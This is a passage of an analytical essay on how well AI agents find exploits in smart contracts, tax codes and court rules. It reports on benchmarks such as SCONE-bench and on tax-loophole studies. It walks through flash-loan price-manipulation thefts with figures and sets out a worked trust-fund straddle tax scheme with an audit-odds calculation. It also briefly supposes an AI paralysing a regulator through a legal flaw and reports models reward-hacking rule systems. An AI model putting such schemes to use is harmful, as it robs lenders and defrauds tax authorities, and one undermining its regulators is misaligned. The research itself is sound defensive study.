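In the last row, the lender has paid out $4,500 and holds tokens worth $1,500 at the old price. The trader gains half of the $3,000 the lender loses, and the rest goes to whoever sells tokens to the pool while the price is still high. A lender can protect itself by using a price averaged over several hours or taken from much larger markets.

The trader still needs $3,000, and against a real pool she might need millions. She can borrow the money with a flash loan. A blockchain transaction can contain several steps and is atomic, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. In a flash loan, the borrower takes, uses and repays the money within one transaction. If the repayment is missing, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender bears no risk of default, so it lends to anyone without collateral.

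Qin and colleagues found that the lender Aave had more than $1 billion available for flash loans in September 2020, at a fee of 0.09 per cent. *Flashot* (2021) lists other providers that charged almost nothing. A bank would check a borrower's history before lending even a fraction of this amount, so flash loans remove one of the main advantages held by borrowers with established standing.

### Coding errors and economic attacks

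The exchange and the lender in the example both work as designed, but the lender relies on a price that one customer can move. Exploiting this is an economic attack. In a coding error, by contrast, the program does something its developers didn't intend. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who measured how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts, give the example of Balancer, an exchange that rounded some numbers in the wrong direction. In November 2025 somebody used the error to steal over $120 million.

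Two thefts from bZx, a DeFi lender, show how the categories can overlap. The theft of 18 February 2020, which Qin and colleagues reconstructed, closely resembles the example. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and used 900 ETH of it to buy sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, on two exchanges. bZx took its sUSD price from those exchanges, where the purchases had cut the price of one ether from 268 sUSD to about 108. The attacker bought more sUSD elsewhere at a normal price, deposited all of it with bZx, and borrowed 6,799 ETH against tokens that were worth only about 4,100 ETH. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had made about $635,000, all in one transaction with a fee of $119.

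The theft three days earlier is harder to classify. The attacker got bZx to place a huge order, mostly with its lenders' money, at three times the market price, and then made about $350,000 from the distorted market. *Flashot* lists this as "pump and arbitrage", which sounds like economics. But *FlashSyn* (2022) attributes the theft to a logic bug, because bZx's contract failed to properly apply a check that should have stopped the order.

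Qin and colleagues also calculated how much the attackers could have made. They left the sequence of steps alone and had an ordinary optimisation program choose the amounts, using the public balances from just before each theft. It needed about 6 milliseconds for one theft and 13 for the other. With better amounts, the attackers could have made about $830,000 and $1.1 million, roughly twice what they got. (The program's formulas were approximate, so the researchers corrected some amounts by trial and error on a private copy of the blockchain.)

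So the attackers had the right idea but used the wrong quantities. Anyone could have calculated the right ones using public facts and arithmetic, but someone first had to notice that bZx relied on a price it shouldn't have.

Even that step doesn't always require a theory of markets. The program *FlashSyn* fits approximate formulas to the effects of actions the researchers chose, then searches for a profitable combination. It found a version of the earlier bZx theft that was about 10 per cent more profitable than the attacker's. In one case from an attack on Harvest, another DeFi protocol, it found little more than a third of the attacker's profit. The program contains no explanation of why a small market is easy to move, and it works only because someone has already narrowed down where to look.

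### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a DeFi platform that lent against the market value of its customers' holdings. He traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, and borrowed against contracts whose value followed that price. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation.

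In 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out the commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out the reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button committed a user to repay anything. The platform also measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg hadn't misstated it. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that the word "borrow" implies repayment, that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest, and that people controlled the software and paused it in response to his scheme.

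The acquittal doesn't make every trade on a blockchain legal. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) that the court judged Eisenberg's effect on prices at other trading platforms by its impact on the broader market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed.

Another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, relied on the Eisenberg ruling when she acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno on 16 November 2026. In 2023 they had taken about $25 million from traders whose bots profit by buying just before somebody else's purchase and selling just after it. The brothers baited the bots with transactions of their own, used a software flaw to see the bots' supposedly private orders, and replaced them with different ones. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud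 Statute* (2026), Clarke found no material misrepresentation and wrote that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not fraud in itself. The Block's *Peraire-Bueno brothers acquitted of wire fraud in $25 million Ethereum MEV case* (2026) reports that she also noted that the trades didn't take place on a regulated market, where the alleged conduct would be prohibited.

These rulings matter for the last step of a plan, which is keeping the proceeds. A planner using a tax code has to guess how a judge will read it. But if a program's code is the only rule, a planner who has read it may know nearly everything the institution requires, with little unwritten custom to learn. Relying on this is still risky, because both cases went to trial, one jury convicted and the other couldn't agree, and an appeal court may yet reject Subramanian's reasoning.

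### What AI agents stole in simulation

Because the facts are public, researchers can also rerun these thefts on copies of a blockchain. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues, working with Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published SCONE-bench. It contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets 60 minutes with a copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, and succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency.

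Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. The models may have learned some of these attacks in training, since people publish detailed accounts of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 made up 92 per cent of that value.

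Xiao and colleagues then looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They began with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 tokens that were being traded, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

That is a poor return for checking nearly three thousand contracts. But the researchers used simple filters, and they expected the cost of each discovery to fall quickly as models improved. The flaws were also real, and four days after the agents found one, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

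The following May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 12 newer cases, all from after the tested models' cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12, for $35 million in simulated revenue. The next best model made about $20 million. Anthropic ran the comparison and included only its own models. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. I give that rate less weight than the number of cases exploited, because a few contracts holding large sums can dominate the revenue totals.

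*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger academic test published since, collected 541 real incidents from nine blockchains. On the 200 used to test exploitation, an agent running GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million in simulated profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Because the incidents are historical, contamination could have helped the agent here too.

### What the tests gave the agents

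SCONE-bench gives the agent nearly every operational fact. The test software fetches the contract's source code, its token balances, the current values of its variables and information about the exchanges where its tokens trade, and puts them in the agent's instructions. It also gives the agent a tool for finding the best route between two tokens and a starting balance of a million units of the blockchain's currency, so the agent doesn't have to arrange a flash loan.

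This gives the agents less of an advantage than it seems to, because a real attacker can easily look up the same facts. But since every agent had the facts, the tests can't measure how much they matter. An agent that does well here has shown what it can do when it can read the target's rules and see its money, but not that it could find out the same things about a bank.

The results suggest that facts determine how much a flaw is worth. Xiao and colleagues compared the money lost in 48 real attacks with several measures of the code's complexity and found almost no relationship. The losses seemed to depend instead on how much money the contract held at the time. Even a brilliant attack on an empty contract earns nothing, and an attacker can check the balance beforehand.

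Facts about the surrounding market also matter. On one SCONE-bench problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same flaw. Neither needed a new idea, but Opus 4.5 searched for every pool that traded the vulnerable token and drained them all, while GPT-5 stopped earlier.

### Programming skill and economic reasoning

Both of the new flaws in the scan were coding errors. One contract had a function meant to estimate a user's rewards, but the developers had left out one keyword, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract let anyone name themselves as the recipient of certain fees. The agents needed almost no economics beyond knowing that they could sell tokens on an exchange. A model trained only on programming and given a short note on how to sell the proceeds could probably have found both flaws.

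Price manipulation is a better test of economic reasoning. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 real cases from Ethereum. They told the agent that each contract had a price-manipulation flaw, but not what the flaw was, and counted any profit above $100 as success.

| What the agent had | Profitable attacks, out of 20 |
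|---|---|
| Tools, with accidental access to later transactions | 10 |
| Tools only | 2 |
| Tools and guidance based on the same 20 incidents | 14 |

In the first run, the agent looked up the real attacker's transaction and copied from it. Once the researchers cut off that source, the agent could hardly do the task. The guidance that raised its score to 14 included a list of ways to distort a price, a procedure for auditing a contract, and templates for several kinds of attack.

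The agent identified the central flaw every time, even when it then failed to profit from it. In one case, it assessed several markets separately, decided that none would repay the cost of moving the price, and missed that the real attacker had combined them by borrowing repeatedly. In another, it found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. An earlier version of the test had required a profit of $10,000, and lowering this to $100 made the agent persist longer and succeed more often.

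GPT-5.4 was surely trained on more economics than most economists have read, so it can't have failed for lack of general theory. It did better with a collection of schemes, which resemble Bostrom's idea hazards in that they are more specific than a textbook but usable against many targets. The improvement from 2 to 14 overstates the value of such a collection, because the researchers wrote it from the same incidents they used in the test. It would be more useful to give the agent a catalogue of old attacks and test it on new ones.

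*Prompt to Pwn* (2025), an earlier study of automated attacks, also points out that finding a flaw and profiting from it are separate abilities. Which one agents do better varies. In CyberChainBench, the best score was 43.7 per cent for exploitation and 37.5 per cent for detection. This may be due to the grading, because an agent can make money from a contract without describing its flaw in the terms the examiner expects.

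I don't think anyone can yet measure how much of the models' success comes from programming and how much from economics. Programming probably accounts for most of it, since the agents in these experiments found and used coding errors much more reliably than they profited from distorted prices. Mythos Preview may have narrowed the gap, but Cheng and colleagues don't sort their 12 cases into coding errors and economic attacks.

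### Stolen keys and deceived staff

SCONE-bench leaves out attacks that used stolen keys or social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), because its agents could not attempt them. Those attacks accounted for most of the money stolen in 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted over $3.4 billion in thefts from January to early December, according to Asia Times.

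The largest was the February theft from Bybit, a centralised exchange, which is a company that holds its customers' cryptocurrency. Bybit lost $1.4 billion according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025), or $1.5 billion according to Chainalysis. The FBI blamed North Korea. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports that breaches of private keys at centralised services made up 88 per cent of the value stolen in the first three months of the year. That figure must include Bybit, because the quarter's other thefts were too small to account for it.

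Excluding Bybit, thefts from individuals' wallets made up 37 per cent of the year's losses, or about $700 million. Together with Bybit, they account for roughly two-thirds of the total. The methods Fortune describes include North Koreans taking jobs at crypto companies to get privileged information, and messages with links that give thieves access to a victim's wallet. These methods depend on names, access rights and habits that are not recorded on any blockchain. Anyone could see that Bybit's accounts held a large sum, but moving it required the keys or influence over the people who used them.

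DeFi itself lost relatively little in 2025, even though the amount of money in it had recovered. One reason may be that defenders can also read the blockchain and see any preparations an attacker makes there, although the attacker can still rehearse in private. In September 2025, a monitoring firm noticed suspicious activity around the lender Venus 18 hours before an attack, and Venus paused its operations and recovered the money within hours.

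The balance may have changed in 2026. Bloomberg reported that thieves stole almost $600 million in two attacks in April, and that the number of DeFi exploits nearly doubled that month to a record. Investigators at the analysis firm TRM Labs think the thieves used AI to choose targets and design the two attacks, but they infer this from the attacks' sophistication. Most of the other exploits were small, as one would expect from cheap automated scanning, though people with better tools could produce the same pattern.

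## Finding legal loopholes with AI

Anyone can read a tax code and look for flaws, as with a smart contract. Someone can profit from a flawed contract as soon as they send the right transaction, but a tax loophole saves money only once a suitable taxpayer uses it and officials let the result stand. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on the first step, finding the flaw.

### Loopholes and regulatory arbitrage

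A loophole is a gap between what a rule says and what its makers wanted it to achieve. A common way to profit from one is regulatory arbitrage, which the law professor Victor Fleischer described in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Suppose a company borrows $10 million for a hundred years and pays interest only in years when it makes a profit. The lender's position is much like a shareholder's, but the company will try to deduct the payments from its taxable profit as interest, which it couldn't do with dividends.

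The economist Joseph Stiglitz identified three types of tax avoidance in 1985. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) added a fourth, legal cleverness, and sorted 36 known American strategies by type.

| Type | What happens | Example | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between taxpayers | Income moves to somebody who pays less tax | A shop owner pays a salary to her student son | 5 |
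| Tax-rate arbitrage | Income turns into a kind with a lower rate | A founder takes profit as a capital gain instead of salary | 0 |
| Deferral | The tax falls due later | An employee postpones a bonus until retirement | 10 |
| Legal cleverness | The wording lets somebody escape the tax entirely | An American claims an $80 loss that a foreigner suffered | 21 |

Stiglitz's three types follow from general theory. Anyone who knows that tax rates differ between people and between kinds of income could think of the first two without reading a tax code. The third, deferral, requires only an understanding of interest. At 5 per cent a year, a $1,000 tax bill due in ten years costs about $614 today. But nobody could derive the $80 loss from economics, because it depends on how particular provisions treat property in a trust.

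More than half of the 36 strategies rely on legal cleverness, which suggests that the text of the rules matters a great deal. However, the researchers chose strategies that depend on legal wording and left out those that exploit uncertainty about an asset's value, so the proportion among all tax schemes may be lower.

### Searching encoded rules

A search for loopholes has roughly four stages:

1. Read the rules and work out which moves they allow.
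2. Put several moves together in a sequence.
3. Check each step against the text.
4. Estimate how much the sequence gains over the ordinary way of doing things.

The second stage makes the search large. With 20 possible moves at each step, there are 160,000 (20⁴) four-step sequences and 3.2 million five-step sequences.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, had a program carry out this search explicitly. They translated about a dozen legal sources into code, covering the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. The program controlled a multinational company with one patent and could create subsidiaries, license the patent or transfer it. Revenue in each country was fixed, so complete plans differed in profit because of their legal structure.

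When the researchers ranked the plans, profits fell in sharp steps, whereas they would have been nearly the same if the law had treated equivalent structures alike. The most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law about three times per plan, compared with less than once in the other groups. A second program searched for what the profitable plans had in common and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This arrangement is the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

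The program did not need a theory of taxation to find the tax scheme. But Fratrič and colleagues had that scheme in mind when they chose the countries and laws, so they had done much of the search themselves. They also found that language models could not reliably turn legal rules into code, which they named as the main obstacle to wider use.

Court procedure has exploitable rules too. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side chose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents or offering to settle. One exploitable sequence starts with a bankruptcy filing that freezes the case for 60 steps, followed by a series of document requests that runs up the opponent's costs. Each move is valid, but the sequence has little to do with who is right.

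A small neural network trained on no legal text had the highest win rate, 74 per cent. It took 13 numbers describing the case as input and learned by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o, choosing moves directly, won 43 per cent of the time. But the network had trained against a simple hand-written strategy, and in a league where all the methods played each other, it was rated level with that strategy at the bottom. Like the tax search, the simulation suggests that a system can exploit rules without general theory if somebody has first reduced them to a short list of moves with known effects.

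### Inventing tax strategies from the text

Language models can work from the legal text without encoding it first. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), an article for tax professionals, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme recalled their 2022 prediction that AI would find tax strategies this way, without internal government data or laborious coding of the rules.

The test used 36 tax strategies. Twenty-nine came from the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) published list of abusive transactions, and the other seven came from court decisions, an IRS news release and publicised flaws in the 2017 tax law. The public sources never give enough detail to carry out a strategy, because the IRS doesn't want to hand out instructions. A tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy.

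The resulting file contained the relevant legal text, the background facts, the goals, the steps and an analysis of why the steps arguably work. In the missing-step test, the researchers deleted one step and asked a model to fill it in. They did this for 144 steps with three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5) and an older type of model for comparison. At best, the answers exactly matched the deleted step in only slightly more than half the cases.

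In a harder test, the model received the legal text, background and goals but none of the steps, and had to write the whole strategy. The researchers ran this test on only two models, both from 2024, because a tax lawyer had to grade each of the 72 answers.

| Model | Fully working strategies | Average grade, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 11 of 36 | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 36 | 1.23 |

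To count as fully working, a strategy had to succeed under the legal text supplied and be commercially realistic, but it could differ completely from the known one. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think the models had memorised little, since a model that had memorised the known strategies could have repeated them for full marks. The low scores make that a fair inference, but some of the 18 successes could still have been partly memorised.

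### A scheme that nobody had published

One of o1-preview's 11 working strategies was apparently new, as the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing like it. The strategy uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools money from trusts it manages, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one gains whatever the other loses.

In an example with invented numbers, the fund holds $10 million, of which $8 million belongs to one taxpayer. It enters a straddle, and one side is soon down $1 million while the other is up the same amount. The fund closes the losing side and passes the loss on to its participants. The other participants then put in another $30 million. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side and passes on the gain.

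| | The taxpayer | The other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund at first | 80% ($8 million) | 20% ($2 million) |
| Share of the $1 million loss | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Share after the new money arrives | 20% ($8 million) | 80% ($32 million) |
| Share of the $1 million gain | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Result for tax purposes | $600,000 loss | $600,000 gain |

The taxpayer's stake is worth $8 million throughout, but she can report a loss of $600,000. If that loss offsets income taxed at 30 per cent, she saves $180,000. Congress restricted straddles to stop people from claiming the loss in one year and the gain in a later one. This scheme avoids the restriction because the fund closes both sides within one year.

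The scheme uses an old economic idea, moving income from one taxpayer to others, as in Stiglitz's first type. It is new in combining the rules for dividing a common trust fund's results with the rules on straddles. This combination is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, and the model produced it from general knowledge and a few pages of rule text, without any operational facts.

However, the researchers had chosen those pages from the hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance that make up American tax law. Every prompt contained only the portions that a known strategy needed and a goal that those portions could achieve. The test measured whether a model could combine the right provisions, but someone starting from the whole tax code would have to find them first.

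### Altered statutes

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested models with less help. The name comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that the developer doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that disrupts government or society as soon as somebody points it out, with no lawsuit needed, and takes weeks or months to fix.

The main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. Many people hold a second citizenship through another country's laws without knowing it, and in 2017 several members of parliament turned out to be dual citizens. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Nobody made money from this directly, but an AI system seeking influence could use such a flaw to paralyse a regulator that obstructed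 it.

For the test, lawyers changed a few words of real legislation so that an important part stopped working. In one case they narrowed some definitions so that the text still looked natural but the law no longer covered conduct it was supposed to prohibit. The models received the original and altered texts, shortened to the relevant sections, and had to explain what had gone wrong and why it mattered.

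The best of six models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10 per cent, and the others scored between 1.85 and 6.67 per cent. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so even that score is consistent with almost no ability. Sadler and Sherburn don't give the number of puzzles, but all six scores fit a set of nine exactly. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on all 25 responses they checked, though 25 is a small sample when correct answers are this rare.

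Models could invent a working tax strategy about a quarter of the time but couldn't spot an error that the lawyer had planted in a statute. One reason may be that the tax prompts stated a goal that many different answers could achieve. In the altered statutes, only the planted error counted, even if a model found a real flaw somewhere else.

### Simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested loophole-finding on a larger scale with SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are real regulations, on matters such as airline tickets and drug patents, with later amendments removed. Another 20 have loopholes that the researchers planted in realistic settings. The last 20 put the same planted loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

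The researchers trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely in future. Each round worked like this:

1. The model reads the rules and a list of what earns points, and writes six plans in ordinary language. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulates what would happen and awards points.
3. The system turns successful exploits into new rules that forbid them.
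4. The model trains on its scores and tries again under the stricter rules.

After ten rounds, the researchers compared the plans with the amendments regulators had made. The plans had exploited 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the amendments later closed (recall), and 90.85 per cent of the plans the researchers counted matched at least one amendment (precision).

Those figures look less impressive compared with plain repeated sampling, in which the untrained model wrote sixty plans. The table gives recall as a percentage.

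| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes, realistic setting | Planted loopholes, invented world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

On the real regulations, training added 7.5 points, and precision rose from 84.34 to 90.85 per cent. The model therefore had most of the ability before this training. In the invented worlds, repeated sampling did better than training.

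The invented worlds test whether a model needs the names of real institutions to find loopholes. When a school became a magical academy, reinforcement learning scored about the same and repeated sampling scored 16 points higher, though it isn't clear why the invented setting helped. The model could therefore find these loopholes from the structure of the rules, which the researchers had kept the same.

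This doesn't show that general theory is unnecessary. The experiment removed the names but left the rule text and whatever Qwen3-30B had learned in training about how people get around rules. That training covered a vast amount of text, and the planted loopholes were of well-known types, such as reporting a figure that just meets a threshold.

### Contamination and the model as judge

The real regulations have the opposite problem, because their loopholes are already well known. In the airline case, the traveller earns points for arriving cheaply, and the model's plan recommends "hidden city" ticketing (buying a longer journey and getting off at the stopover). Travellers have written about this trick for years, and the plan uses their name for it. In the drug patent case, the model's exploits matched the reforms of 2003 and 2013 in chronological order, then some reforms that Congress has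 debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues treat this last group as evidence of novelty, but a model trained on text about the debate could have produced the same exploits.

A language model also simulated the consequences and decided whether plans matched amendments. It credited the airline plan, a single rather general paragraph, with matching nine of the ten amendments. To check these decisions, people labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and the model's decisions matched their final verdict on 93. One of its mistakes was to count a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as a match for a rule banning them, although such a plan obeys the rule. People also accepted about 90 per cent of the simulator's interpretations of what a plan proposed to do.

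Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely learned which plans the simulator scores highly. This is unlikely, because the model picked the higher-scoring of two plans only 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. None of the checks shows that the plans would work on a real airline or tax office, and the researchers say they offer evidence of a mechanism but do not measure economic damage.

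### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* tests newer models on American corporate tax research, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64 per cent. Models do best on calculations, where the top score is 87.97 per cent. No model exceeds 74 per cent on identifying which rules and rulings apply to a case. The tax-strategy study did not test this skill because it supplied the legal authorities, though the benchmark tests it only on ordinary research questions.

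*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), an earlier paper, also suggests that knowing where to look is hard. GPT-4o answered better when asked to reason step by step about a known inconsistency in the US tax code, but it struggled to find the inconsistency without expert guidance.

The scores from 2024 and 2025 probably understate what current systems can do, because newer models have improved so much at related tasks. It would be useful to repeat the from-scratch test with a 2026 model that has the whole tax code and a search tool. The main difficulty is grading the answers, because many tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

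### From a loophole to money

An AI system that has found a loophole can't use it without people whose circumstances fit. The straddle scheme requires a taxpayer with a large income to shelter and trust money in the right sort of fund. The $80 loss in the first table requires a foreigner who owns an asset that has fallen from $100 to $20. These are operational facts about particular people, which aren't in the tax code.

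The scheme also needs willing counterparties. In the straddle example, the bank has to agree to the trades, and the other participants have to put in $30 million at the right moment. Those participants also take on a taxable gain of $600,000, so the scheme saves no tax overall unless they pay tax at a lower rate or have losses of their own. They would presumably want a share of the benefit.

The next step is to get an adviser's opinion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a viable strategy, which has a reasonable basis in some legal authority, from a correct one, which would win in court. A taxpayer who discloses a viable strategy may avoid penalties even if it later fails. A model's assessment can't reliably replace an adviser's. When the researchers altered all 36 strategies so that they would definitely fail, Claude 4 still classified 20 as viable. Models also sometimes cite authorities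 that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) calls this "a substantive legal failure" because tax practice depends on sources that others can check.

Even a plan that follows a statute's wording exactly can fail, because courts apply anti-avoidance doctrines. The classic American case is Gregory v. Helvering (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned, without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it a few days later, which passed the shares to her. Each step fitted the statute on corporate reorganisations, but the Supreme Court held that the new company had no business purpose and that this wasn't the kind of transaction Congress had meant the statute to cover.

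Courts have since developed related doctrines. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can treat a series of connected steps as one. The economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's position meaningfully apart from tax and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The taxpayer in the straddle example has $8 million before and after, so a court might well disregard her loss. Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule since 2013. Textbooks cover all of these rules, but how a judge will apply them is part of law in action.

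Most taxpayers hope that the question never reaches a judge. Let S be the tax saved, F the fees, a the chance that the tax authority examines the scheme, l the chance of losing if it does, and π the penalty as a share of the unpaid tax. Ignoring interest, the expected gain is

G = S − F − a × l × (1 + π) × S

Suppose the $180,000 saving requires $40,000 in fees, and the taxpayer would lose in court 80 per cent of the time if audited. The American penalty for an undisclosed transaction without economic substance is 40 per cent of the unpaid tax. With a 5 per cent chance of an audit, the taxpayer's expected gain is about $130,000, even though the scheme would probably fail in court. With a 90 per cent chance, she expects to lose about $41,000. She breaks even when the chance of an audit is roughly 69 per cent.

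For a tax loophole, the chance of an audit matters more than whether the legal argument is right. That chance depends on which returns the tax authority selects and what its staff have learned to look for, and the published law contains neither. It also rises once the authority knows about a scheme. The IRS requires taxpayers to report the schemes on its list, so a loophole found by reading the public record may already be on that list and worthless.

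### Use by tax authorities and drafters

That gives tax authorities a reason to search for loopholes themselves. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to sell tax schemes. The IRS could use a model to generate strategies, have lawyers check the promising ones, and close the loopholes before many taxpayers find them.

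An AI system would have the same trouble as a tax adviser in checking whether a strategy works. About three quarters of the strategies in the from-scratch test didn't fully work, and models were poor at telling which. For the reasoning models, the correlation between their grades and the expert's was at most 0.48, where 1 means that both rank the strategies in the same order.

Drafters can use AI to look for loopholes before anyone can exploit them. Sadler and Sherburn told the models to act as reviewers for the office that drafts Australia's federal laws and to find critical flaws before an act took effect. Fratrič and colleagues would like public bodies to run every new law through a search like theirs and publish the results. Drafters have an advantage over tax planners because they can change a sentence in a bill without needing a taxpayer, a bank or a favourable judge.

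But a change of wording doesn't always close the loophole. Liu and colleagues ran five of their real regulations for 100 rounds instead of ten, adding a new rule whenever the model found an exploit. The model kept finding more, up to 65 in the airline case. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit without removing the incentive behind it, so later plans did much the same thing in language that complied with the ban.

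## Trading on financial theory: Long-Term Capital Management and AI traders

Unlike a tax scheme, a trade in the financial markets doesn't need to survive a judge's scrutiny, but it can fail even when the reasoning behind it is right, because the trader can run out of money before it pays off. The best-known example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund (a private investment fund that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices). John Meriwether, who had led a celebrated group of bond traders at the bank Salomon Brothers, started it in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared a Nobel prize in 1997 for their work on pricing options. Few organisations have known more financial theory, yet the fund nearly went bankrupt in 1998.

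### Betting that two prices will converge

LTCM's main strategy was the convergence trade. *Arbitrage*, a chapter of MacKenzie's 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives a simple example. The newest US government bond is easier to sell quickly than a slightly older one, so investors pay a little more for it, although the government is equally sure to repay both. This premium should disappear when the newest bond soon becomes an older one. A trader therefore buys the older bond and sells the newer one short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender.

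Suppose the older bond costs $100 and the newer one $101. The trader puts up $4 of its own money and borrows the rest. If we ignore interest and the cost of borrowing the bond, these are the possible results:

| What happens | Older bond | Newer bond | Profit or loss | Return on the $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise and both bonds fall | $95 | $96 | 0 | 0 |
| The prices converge | $98 | $98 | +$1 | +25% |
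| The gap widens to $3 | $99 | $102 | −$2 | −50% |
| The gap widens to $5 | $98 | $103 | −$4 | −100% |

The trade depends only on the gap, not on where interest rates go. But a profit of $1 on a $100 bond is tiny, so traders use leverage, buying with borrowed money. At $25 of assets for each dollar of equity (the trader's own money), a 1 per cent gain on the assets is a 25 per cent gain on the equity, and a 4 per cent fall wipes out the equity. In the last row, the trader is ruined even if the prices converge a month later.

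Leverage can also force a trader to sell well before that. Suppose a fund has $25 of assets and $24 of debt, and the assets lose 2 per cent. It now has $24.50 of assets and 50 cents of equity, a ratio of 49 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1, it has to sell $12 of assets, nearly half of what it owns. Those sales push prices further against the fund and anyone else with the same trade.

### The rise and collapse of the fund

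LTCM returned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly under 20 per cent in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the American financial regulators in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. At the end of 1997 the fund gave $2.7 billion back to investors, leaving $4.8 billion of equity. It apparently kept its positions as large as before, so its leverage rose.

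On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed to buy the assets that were safest and easiest to sell. These were mostly the assets that LTCM had sold short, so the price gaps it had expected to close grew wider.

| Date | LTCM's equity |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion |

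Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had more than $125 billion of assets at the end of August, over 25 times its equity at the start of the year and about 54 times the equity it had left. By 21 September its trading partners were demanding all the collateral they could get, and the fund might have defaulted within two days. Fourteen financial firms then put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted their talks but contributed no money. The firms had good reason to pay, because LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could together lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted.

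### What the theory did not supply

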